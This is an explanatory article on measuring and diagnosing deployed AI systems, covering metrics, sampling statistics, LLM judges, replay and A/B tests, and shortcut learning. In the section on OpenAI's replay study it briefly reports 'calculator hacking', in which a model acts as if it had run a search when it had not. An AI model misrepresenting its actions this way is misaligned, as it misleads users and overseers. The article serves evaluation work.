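# Evaluation and diagnosis of deployed AI systems: measuring outcomes and explaining causes

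## Two questions about a deployed AI system

Evaluating a deployed AI system means measuring whether it meets its objectives, and diagnosing it means establishing why it behaves as it does. Developers also test systems before release, but mostly under controlled conditions, and the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so good laboratory results are weak evidence of how a system will perform in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, found wide agreement that measurement should continue after release, but much less agreement on methods or even vocabulary.

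A hypothetical retailer runs a customer-support assistant built on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. Customers write in about late parcels and refunds, and the assistant either resolves the request or hands it to a member of staff. It resolved 91% of requests in March and 83% in June.

A manager who sees those figures will want to know whether the assistant still does its job. That depends on the target, since the June figure meets a target of 80% but not one of 90%. The manager will also want to know what caused the fall, which the two percentages don't show. The supplier may have switched to a new version of the model. Someone may have edited the assistant's instructions or let a page of the returns policy go out of date. Customers may have started bringing harder problems, in which case the assistant may be working as well as it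 did in March. Any of these could have lowered the figure to 83%, and they call for different responses.

### Measuring results and finding causes

Outcome evaluation means measuring whether a system's outputs or effects meet a stated objective, without investigating what produced them. A correct output doesn't always lead to the intended effect. Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford (2018), in *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, warned that a model's accuracy is distinct from its impact on the organisation around it. For the retailer, a correct reply about a refund is an output, and money arriving in the customer's account is an effect. To judge either, the retailer needs ground truth, which is the correct answer or true result to compare it with. A closed support ticket is only a proxy for ground truth, because customers also close tickets when they give up.

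Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of a system after deployment. Rao and colleagues divide it into six kinds, which cover areas such as security, legal compliance and effects on society. The March and June figures are an example of the simplest kind, which they call functionality monitoring. It checks whether the system still works as intended.

Diagnosing a behaviour means establishing its cause well enough to predict what would change it. An explanation that doesn't support such a prediction may be plausible, but it isn't a diagnosis. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a clinical AI that performs worse for some groups of patients. Observing the gap identifies a problem, but choosing a sensible remedy requires knowing what causes it. People who run such systems have noticed the lack of methods for tracing causes.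 One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?"

Backtracking usually begins with a trace, the recorded sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs in one run of a system. A trace from the support assistant might contain the customer's message, the policy page the assistant retrieved, its query to the order database, the result and the final reply. Suppose the reply quoted a returns deadline that no longer applied, and the trace shows that the assistant had retrieved an old policy page. The page was old because the nightly job that refreshes the policy pages had stopped, and the job had stopped because a password expired. The expired password is the root cause, meaning the earliest cause that someone can act on and whose removal would have prevented the failure. This definition excludes earlier causes that nobody would reverse, such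 as the retailer's decision to sell shoes online.

### The model and the system

The expired password was a problem outside the neural network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs, often one that has learned from data. Its glossary defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components to make an application that people can use. The retailer's model is the trained network it rents from a supplier. Its system is that network together with the prompt (the standing instructions that the retailer's staff wrote), the order database and other tools, and the feed of policy pages. The results also depend on what customers ask and how they ask it.

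A system can get worse while its model stays exactly the same. In the spring of 2026 users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, complained that its work had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the trained network:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium.
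- On 26 March it released a change to clear old reasoning, once, from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the assistant carried on with less and less record of why it had done what it had done.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short.

The changes reached different groups of users on different dates, and together they looked like a broad, uneven decline. People are inclined to blame the model when they see this pattern.

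Tests of the model alone will miss causes of this kind. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models, give a limited view of the wider system. It notes that the system's failures may come from data collection or from the way its parts fit together. Casper and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to record the system's version, its environment, the task and the criteria for success. Without this record, the retailer could not tell which assistant scored 91%.

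### What makes an explanation causal

An explanation is causal when it lets us work out what would have happened if one factor had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes the interventionist account, on which "C causes E" is true if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of E's values. An intervention here is a manipulation of C that can affect E only through C. On this account, a good explanation lets us answer a range of what the philosopher James Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

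Many apparent explanations fail the test. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Every statement in an explanation that cites the pills may be true, but the pills explain nothing, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

Now let C be the version of the assistant's instructions and E the share of requests it resolves. Suppose the retailer edited the instructions in May and launched a new product line in the same week. Either change could explain the fall in E from March to June, and the retailer can't tell which did from the two monthly figures alone. But it can take a batch of June requests and run each one twice, once with the old instructions and once with the new, keeping everything else the same. If the old instructions do no better, the edit did not cause the fall.

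Anthropic tested an instruction about short replies in its own prompt for several weeks before release, and its chosen evaluations showed no decline. During the later investigation, its engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place, for both models tested, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. The drop is small and comes from a single evaluation, but removing lines provides evidence of causation that a graph of complaints over time would not.

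A causal claim also holds only over some range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a spring, which pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it but breaks if they stretch it too far. Similarly, the old instructions might fix the handling of refund requests in English but not help with any other requests, and a careful diagnosis would include that limit.

None of this requires a full account of how the system works. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery even if no one knows how the drug works, which is one reason some people hold that good results are enough. A correct explanation also doesn't have to be one that people can follow. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that adding complexity to an explanation makes it harder to understand but no less an explanation. I think most engineers would agree with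 them about what counts as an explanation, but someone repairing a broken assistant needs one short enough to use.

### Three levels of "why"

Two causal explanations of the same behaviour can both be correct but answer different questions. In 1963 the zoologist Niko Tinbergen separated four questions about why an animal does what it does, including which internal mechanism produces the behaviour and how the behaviour develops over the animal's lifetime. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies both questions to AI, where "development" covers the training data and engineering methods through which a machine acquires its behaviour. Explaining a deployed system's behaviour also requires a level that covers the system around the model, because much can go wrong there.

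Suppose that part of the retailer's fall comes from the assistant refusing refunds it should grant. One explanation concerns the conditions in which the system runs. A new sentence in the prompt urges caution with refunds, and the refusals stop when it is removed. A second explanation describes the computation inside the model between the request and the refusal. It identifies which of the network's internal numbers carry the relevant information, and which ones an engineer could alter to turn the refusal into a refund. A third concerns the training that produced the model, in which the supplier may have rewarded caution about money. All three explanations can be true of the same refusal. The retailer can edit its prompt the same day, but only the supplier can retrain the model.

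The computation is the hardest of these to determine. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. So, unlike with an ordinary program, nobody can work out the mechanism from the design.

Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for the source of a behaviour by changing the prompts, roles, objectives and constraints. If the behaviour persists, its source is probably in the model; if it changes, the source is probably in the surroundings. This test is easy to try and a sensible first step, but it cannot separate the model's computation from its training, and a case from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shows how it can mislead.

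OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a tendency in several of the company's models to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Later counts showed that the mentions were concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of the traffic. This concentration suggests that prompts were the cause, and the Nerdy prompt did explain part of it.

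The rest came from training. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training reinforces those that score well. When its researchers compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, they found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. This didn't explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. The researchers tracked mentions with and without the prompt over the course of training, saw both rise by nearly the same proportion, and concluded that the habit had spread from outputs with the prompt to those without it. A second training run without the reward would have given stronger evidence than these parallel rises, but the explanation fits what they found. They also didn't need to explain the network's internal computation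 to reach it.

### What each activity needs and how it fails

An evaluation can be accurate and still support the wrong conclusion. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) attributes this problem to using observations gathered for one purpose as evidence for another claim. For example, the retailer's count of closed tickets may be useful for planning staff rotas but poor evidence that customers got help.

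Monitoring adds the risk that the measure itself changes. Many organisations use a second AI model as a judge to grade the first, and *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that both models can change after release. It recommends having the judge re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, which exposes changes in the judge, and having clinicians review new cases, since the old ones may no longer resemble current patients. If the retailer relies on such a judge, an update to the judge alone could lower the system's score from 91 to 83.

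The usual danger in diagnosis is an explanation that is convincing but false. The quickest way to investigate why an assistant refused a refund is to ask it, and it will generally give a reason. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) warns that such reasons are often plausible but may have no relation to the computation that produced the decision.

| Activity | What it takes in | What it produces | Who uses it | How it can be wrong |
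|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome evaluation | A sample of outputs or effects, ground truth, a stated objective | A score to set against the objective | Managers, buyers, regulators | The measure misses the objective, or the sample differs from real use |
| Monitoring | Live requests, results and complaints over time | A trend, and warnings when it shifts | Operations staff, safety teams | The judge or the mix of cases changes, or a narrow measure misses the decline |
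| Diagnosis | Traces, records of changes, interventions, model internals, training data | A cause, and a prediction of what would change the behaviour | Engineers, suppliers, incident investigators | A coincidence passes for a cause, or a true cause accounts for only part of the behaviour |

In practice people move back and forth between these rows. With Claude Code, some of the first useful measurements came from outside the company, whose own use and evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problem. InfoQ (2026), a software trade publication, reports that Stella Laurenzo published an independent analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the assistant had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Her counts described the change in behaviour closely enough to narrow the search for the cause, though such counts cannot by themselves identify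 a bug in how the product stores old reasoning.

Once evaluators suspect a cause, they can use measurement to test it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) proposes mechanism verification, in which evaluators check logs and records of behaviour to see whether a benefit or harm came about in the supposed way. For a hospital alarm that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, it also suggests asking whether the alarm finds patients who are not already receiving antibiotics. If doctors began treating a patient before the alarm sounded, the alarm did little to help the patient recover. One proposal would count interpreting a model's internals as a form of evaluation in its own right.

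Similarly, if the retailer's engineers blame the May edit to the instructions, they are predicting that restoring the old text will bring the resolution rate on comparable requests back to about 91%. If the rate rises only to 85%, the edit was a cause, but most of the fall is still unexplained.

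## Measuring whether a deployed system does its job

How the retailer's staff measure the rate determines whether they can tell a recovery to 91% from a recovery to 85%. They have to decide what counts as success, which requests to examine and who judges them, and then work out how much the result could have moved by chance.

### From an objective to a metric

The retailer wants customers to get their problems solved. A metric turns that objective into something staff can count by specifying the unit (a message, a conversation or a customer), the conditions for success and how long to wait before judging. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, uses a support agent as its main example and counts a request as resolved if the agent doesn't hand it to a person and the customer doesn't make contact again within seven days. This is stricter than counting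 closed tickets, because it excludes customers who close a ticket and write again the next morning. However, it still counts customers who give up for good as successes, and it can't be calculated until a week has passed.

An assistant could also raise its resolution rate by granting every refund. The retailer therefore needs limits on other quantities, such as refunds granted against policy, response time and cost. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), which concerns systems that route tasks between AI workflows, recommends setting such limits before testing begins. It also recommends reporting results separately for each slice, a subset of cases that share a feature such as language or task type. A change that improves the handling of delivery questions but worsens the handling of refunds may leave the overall average unchanged.

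### Choosing and labelling a sample

Staff can't read every conversation, so they log them all and examine a sample. The log should hold the request, the reply, the version of the system and whatever happened afterwards. If every logged request is equally likely to be selected, the success rate in the sample estimates the rate in the log. Reading only the complaints would uncover many failures but not show how common they are.

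A simple random sample often contains too few requests from a small group to estimate that group's success rate reliably. If 2% of requests are in Spanish, a sample of 400 will contain about eight of them. The retailer can draw a separate sample of 100 Spanish requests, report their success rate, and weight that rate at 2% when calculating the overall rate.

A sample can represent only the requests that had a chance of entering it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so their rates best describe the remaining traffic. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that records of past work similarly omit tasks that someone rejected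 before they entered the queue. The retailer's log also omits customers who saw the chat window but phoned instead.

Someone then has to label each sampled request as a success or a failure. Written rules help, and so does having two people label some of the same requests, since their disagreements show where the definition of success is vague. Reviewers also report faults that aren't there. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, a second check tried to refute each of 147 suspected faults, and 85 survived.

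### How much a sample can show

Suppose the staff label 400 randomly chosen requests and find that 368 succeeded, which is 92%. Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for a proportion p in a sample of n is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) ≈ 0.0136

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 92%, from about 89.3% to 94.7%. Intervals built this way contain the true rate in roughly 95 samples out of 100.

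If next month's sample gives 90%, down from 92%, the retailer can't tell whether anything has changed. Both figures contain sampling error, so the margin on their difference is about four points either way, twice the size of the apparent fall. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 92% to 90%, the staff would need to label about 3,200 requests in each month. Small changes take so many labels to detect because halving the width of an interval requires four times as many. For the larger fall from 91% to 83%, even 400 requests from each month would give an interval of about 3 to 13 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

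The simple formula breaks down when failures are very rare. With no failures in 100 requests, it gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty that the system never fails. Zhang, Wang and Lei use the Wilson interval, which in that case allows a true failure rate of up to 3.7%. Both formulas also assume that cases are independent, but ten messages from one customer carry less information than ten from different customers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares pairs of comments on 82 scientific papers, handles this by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single pairs and measuring how much the result varies.

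Setting an alarm threshold involves a tradeoff between false alarms and missed drops in performance. Suppose a system's true success rate is 92% and staff label 400 requests a week. An alarm that goes off when the measured rate is below 89.3% will go off by chance about once in 40 weeks, but if the true rate drops to 90%, it will go off in only about a third of weeks. Lowering the threshold to 87.9% almost eliminates false alarms, but the same drop then triggers the alarm in only about one week in twelve. A hospital should probably accept more false alarms than a shoe shop, because a missed drop could do more harm. Keeping a running total of weekly shortfalls detects small, lasting drops sooner than judging each week alone.

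### Letting a model do the grading

Producing 3,200 labels a month takes a lot of reading, so the retailer may prefer to use a model as the judge. The judge will miss some failures and flag some acceptable replies, and people can label a small set of replies to measure how often it makes each error. Its sensitivity is the share of true failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies it doesn't flag.

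The flagged replies are a mixture of failures it caught and acceptable replies it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true failure rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

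Suppose the retailer's judge flags 12% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated failure rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. At that rate, about 93 of every 1,000 replies are failures, and the judge flags about 75 of them. It also wrongly flags about 45 of the 907 acceptable replies, for a total of 120, or 12%.

Without correction, an LLM judge's scores can overstate or understate a system's accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its raw scores are too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. They also shrink differences, so a real improvement of ten points appears as six.

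The corrected figure is less certain than you would expect from the number of graded replies, because sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. If the retailer's judge grades 10,000 replies but people have labelled only 100 failures and 100 acceptable replies, the 95% interval around 9.3% runs from about 4% to nearly 15%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about specificity, since acceptable replies are so common that a small error in the estimated rate at which the judge flags them changes the corrected figure a lot. With 400 labelled acceptable replies, the interval narrows to between 6% and 12%. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot set first and using it to decide which kind of case needs more labels.

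The correction gives a negative number of failures when the flagged rate is below the judge's false-alarm rate, which is 5% for the retailer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used a judge with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and set the estimate to zero whenever the flagged rate was under 3.2%. Such a zero means that the judge can't distinguish the true rate from zero.

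A weak judge causes larger errors because the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, falls to 0 as the judge's accuracy falls to chance. When the denominator is 0.1, a one-point error in the flagged rate moves the estimate by ten points. Zhang, Wang and Lei studied an extreme case, an ordering assistant whose automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. No formula can recover a failure rate from a gate that never flags a failure. The judging model did record many such problems, though. In a corpus of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts, and 113 of those conversations received their bad mark under "brand voice" because the scoring sheet had no suitable heading. Only crashes and a few fixed checks could trigger the gate, so the scores had no effect on it. This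 was a small study of generated conversations at one company, but other teams could easily make the same mistake of not connecting the judge's scores to the gate.

The correction also depends on the judge making the same errors on new replies as on the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, provided the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that this condition can fail when the judge grades different models. On biology questions, the correction's denominator was 0.094 for one model's answers and 0.382 for another's, with the same judge. In one comparison, a correction that used a single calibration for both models confidently ranked the better model as the worse one.

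Fiedler found that another estimator was steadier in simulations. It takes the model's human-labelled success rate and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's success rate on all replies and on the labelled ones. It needs fresh labels for each model. If the retailer's supplier changes the model in May, labels from March aren't enough for either method, because nobody would know whether the judge still makes the same errors.

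### When the right answer comes late or never

Sometimes there is nothing to label yet. The retailer must wait a week for its resolution rate, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Rao and colleagues quote a paper that describes labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Organisations then fall back on signals that don't need labels, but each signal relies on an assumption that can't be checked without them.

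Drift tests check for distribution shift, a change in the inputs a system receives or in how inputs relate to correct answers. The simplest test compares inputs from two periods. If 20% of 1,000 messages in March concerned refunds and 30% of 1,000 did in June, the difference is more than five standard errors, which is far too large to attribute to chance. For free text, an engineer can train a classifier to tell March messages from June messages. If it does better than chance on messages left out of its training, the inputs have changed. The same tests work on outputs, such as the length of replies or the share of refusals.

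The retailer can treat a drift test that detects nothing as good news only if it assumes that the correct answers haven't changed. Suppose it shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the assistant. Customers ask the same questions and the assistant gives the same replies, so neither test detects anything, even though the replies about the returns period are now wrong. A test may also raise an alarm when the assistant is still working well, because what customers write about changes every Christmas.

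Some systems also output a confidence estimate. If a classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 1,000 decisions, about 900 should be right, so a fall in average confidence from 0.94 to 0.88 suggests six more errors per hundred. This works only if the probabilities match actual success rates on new inputs as well as old ones, and they are least likely to match on unfamiliar inputs. Language models are harder to assess this way because they compute probabilities for the next piece of text, and a fluent false sentence can be very probable. They can also output a confidence estimate in words or as a percentage, but the retailer would have to check these estimates against labelled replies before relying on them.

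Complaints, ratings and repeat contacts relate more directly to the objective, but the users who provide them may differ from those who stay silent. Rao and colleagues report one workshop participant's warning that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or that only dissatisfied people answer them. A trend in complaints is informative if the share of unhappy customers who complain stays steady, but adding a feedback button can change that share. The practical approach is to use all these signals to decide where to look, while continuing to label a small random sample.

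### Analysing logs without exposing customers

Customers' messages contain addresses, illnesses and other private details that staff should not read. One approach is to have a model read the messages and show analysts only descriptions of groups of them. In rough outline, Anthropic's tool Clio instructs a model to summarise each conversation and leave out identifying details. Software then clusters similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions only of clusters large enough to hide any individual.

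This clustering can show what people use a system for, including uses nobody thought to look for, but it is much less suited to checking whether the replies were correct. The minimum cluster size protects privacy by removing small groups, so a fault that affects 20 customers may not appear in the results. Clio's developers, whom Rao and colleagues quote, call this a trade-off between privacy and granularity. They also acknowledge that the tool can't determine for certain what a user intended, and that patterns from one AI system may not hold for another.

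Removing names doesn't fully protect privacy. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that timestamps and activity details can let an outsider identify someone. They also cite a study of public chat logs in which software for detecting personal information missed most of the sensitive material in sexually explicit stories. Stronger privacy protection usually makes the data less complete. For example, OpenAI's estimates exclude temporary chats.

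### What the NIST workshops found

Rao and colleagues' report, NIST AI 800-4 (March 2026), is the broadest survey of these difficulties. Its three workshops took place in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of its AI Consortium. (These add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250.) The researchers sorted participants' remarks and excerpts from the 87 papers into their six categories of monitoring:

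- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operational:** whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service.
- **Human factors:** whether people find it transparent and its outputs good.
- **Security:** whether it withstands attacks and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and rules.
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether it promotes human flourishing.

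For functionality, they found no systematic way to compare models in use and no agreed method for setting baselines or the deviations that should trigger action. Other obstacles they list are drift detection, missing ground truth and the burden of tracking results over long periods. Some problems affect every category, including a lack of trusted guidelines, poor sharing of information between companies, and little visibility into the models that organisations buy.

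Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the papers, which the researchers suggest could mean the area is underexplored. Participants wanted to know who uses a system and how those people change their behaviour over time. All this is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but not of how common each problem is, because NIST chose many of the participants and worked from notes of what they said. The papers also stop at June 2025, before most of the studies in this section.

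### Comparing one version with another

Monthly figures alone can't show whether a new prompt caused a change. Four common methods compare versions more directly, and *MetaRoute-Bench* recommends using them in sequence, starting with the one that exposes customers least and ending with the one that gives the strongest evidence.

| Method | What customers receive | What it measures | What it misses |
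|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past traffic | Nothing new | The new version's replies to old requests | Customers' reactions, new kinds of request, live tools |
| Shadow run | Replies from the old version only | The new version's replies to current requests | Customers' reactions |
| Gradual release | The new version, for a small share | Severe faults in real use | Small or slow effects |
| Randomised A/B test | Either version, by chance | The average effect of the change | The path by which it had that effect |

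In a replay, engineers feed logged requests to the new version and grade its output. Williams and colleagues did this at scale for OpenAI. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour in 20 categories. After release, they applied the same graders to real traffic. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated the method after the model's release.

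Across several releases, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that also allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. But for GPT-5.4 the replay was no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many.

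The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. They calculate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched perfectly. Matching is hard when the assistant uses tools, because a replayed assistant mustn't issue real refunds, so OpenAI had another model simulate the results of tool calls. When that model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services, a checking model picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Replay will still probably miss very rare failures, such as one that happens once in 10 million conversations when only one million are replayed.

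A shadow run sends copies of live requests to the new version without showing its replies to customers. *PEAR* (2026), a method for improving an industrial search system, uses the same scoring model in replay and in shadow, but the shadow run uses current requests and live data instead of a historical record. Since nobody sees the new results, the score is still a model's rating of them.

Gradual release gives the new version to a few real customers first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending it 5–10% of traffic, monitoring it for 24–48 hours and restoring the old version if the figures fall. For a retailer with 2,000 requests a day, 5% over two days is 200 requests, which gives a margin of error of nearly four percentage points either side of 92%. Two days is also too short to measure how many customers make contact again within a week. Such a release will therefore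 miss a two-point fall, although it will catch an assistant that has started crashing or replying in the wrong language.

### What a randomised test can and can't show

An A/B test assigns customers to the old or new version at random. Any other differences between the two groups, such as the difficulty of their problems or the time of year, are then due to chance, which the confidence interval around the measured difference in results takes into account. If that interval excludes zero, the test is good evidence that the new version caused the difference. The retailer should randomise by customer rather than by message, so that nobody gets both versions in one conversation.

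An A/B test doesn't show how a change had its effect. Suppose a new prompt raises the resolution rate by three percentage points. The replies may be clearer, or the assistant may be granting refunds more readily, or it may be frustrating customers so much that they stop writing back. The A/B result would be the same in each case, but the retailer would want to keep the prompt only in the first. To tell these explanations apart, the retailer needs further measurements or new tests that change one part of the prompt at a time.

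In a trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. Expert reviewers found better diagnoses, notes and treatment plans in the group with the model, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model. The interval around that estimate ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish that the model reduced treatment failure.

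Better plans didn't clearly lead to better recoveries, possibly because clinicians ignored good advice. In 1,000 cases where the model raised a serious alert, reviewers rated 918 of its responses as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195. Recovery may also depend mostly on what happens outside the clinic, or the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit when so few treatments fail. Randomisation can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers randomly assigned the software but left clinicians free to follow its advice or not.

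### Do test scores predict results in use?

A system can do well on tests and still do poorly when people use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three models and 1,298 people in the UK on ten written medical scenarios. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than a control group who could use any method they liked and mostly searched the web. Scores on exam questions didn't predict these failures, and conversations with simulated patients predicted them only weakly.

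The researchers had to read transcripts to understand the gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, and many participants then left it out of their answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations they read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, so these percentages may not apply to current systems. But the study does show that grading a model's answers to complete descriptions is a poor substitute for watching people use it.

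Companies that run many A/B tests can check whether their offline scores predict the results. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) did this for an AI assistant at Meta in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user would come back within six hours, then used it to score replies to a fixed set of 4,832 conversations. They used past experiments to convert differences in score into predicted changes in engagement over seven days. They then froze the method and checked its predictions against 113 later comparisons from eight A/B experiments.

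The full method reached an F1 score of 81.1%, which combines the share of predicted effects that proved right with the share of real effects it found. The classifier's raw score reached only 34.3% and predicted the wrong direction 31 times, an error the full method never made. Agreement was weaker when the two versions used models of similar capability, which is a limitation because teams most often need to compare small changes. Another limitation is that the outcome measured is engagement. A customer who returns to the retailer's assistant within six hours may be satisfied with it or may still be waiting for a refund.

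Schultzberg explains why a judge that agrees with people about individual replies may still be useless for deciding which changes to release. The judge helps with that decision only if changes that raise its score also raise the real outcome, and checking this requires a set of past changes with both results. In 183 experiments from the media site Upworthy, the relationship was weak even though the score and the outcome were both measured precisely, and under Schultzberg's decision rule every change would have gone to an A/B test. These experiments didn't test AI systems, so they provide little evidence about how often the relationship is weak for assistants.

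Even a strong relationship between scores and resolved requests can weaken over time. If the retailer releases every change with a high enough score and runs A/B tests only on the doubtful ones, it may not notice, because it no longer tests whether high-scoring changes lead to more resolved requests. Schultzberg proposes also running A/B tests on a random sample of high-scoring changes.

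## What a good score leaves unexplained

A score can track real outcomes well without showing how a system achieves them. Suppose the retailer tries two assistants on randomly chosen customers, and each resolves 91% of requests. When a customer asks about a late parcel, the first assistant looks it up in the order database. The second tells every customer to wait two more days, which usually works because most late parcels arrive by then. If the couriers go on strike, the first can still give correct answers, but the second will mislead nearly everyone who asks.

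Researchers call a rule like "wait two days" a shortcut. It gives right answers under the test conditions without using the ability the testers wanted to measure. Testing the system on another 10,000 customers from before the strike wouldn't reveal the shortcut, because it works for them too.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Shortcuts survive training because the data often don't rule them out. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well, with close to the lowest achievable error, on new cases from the same source as the training data. More test cases from that source can't separate these models, but their errors on cases from a different source may differ widely. Which model the process produces depends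 on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a network that classifies images, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would differ by about half a point on the ordinary test and about 11 points on the pixelated one. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict how well it would do on pixelated ones.

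The low average shows only that pixelated images are hard. The spread in the copies' scores is the evidence for underspecification, because copies with the same defect would all have failed to about the same degree. Copies can also behave differently even when they score equally on a harder test. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, all the copies scored close to 26%, but a typical pair gave different answers for about half the images.

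These networks are small and old by today's standards, and the evidence from language models is mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of 45 new training runs on models of up to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), found that training was largely consistent across seeds, apart from some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained with different seeds become less alike during training and that only the larger ones slowly become more alike again, which suggests that scale reduces the problem.

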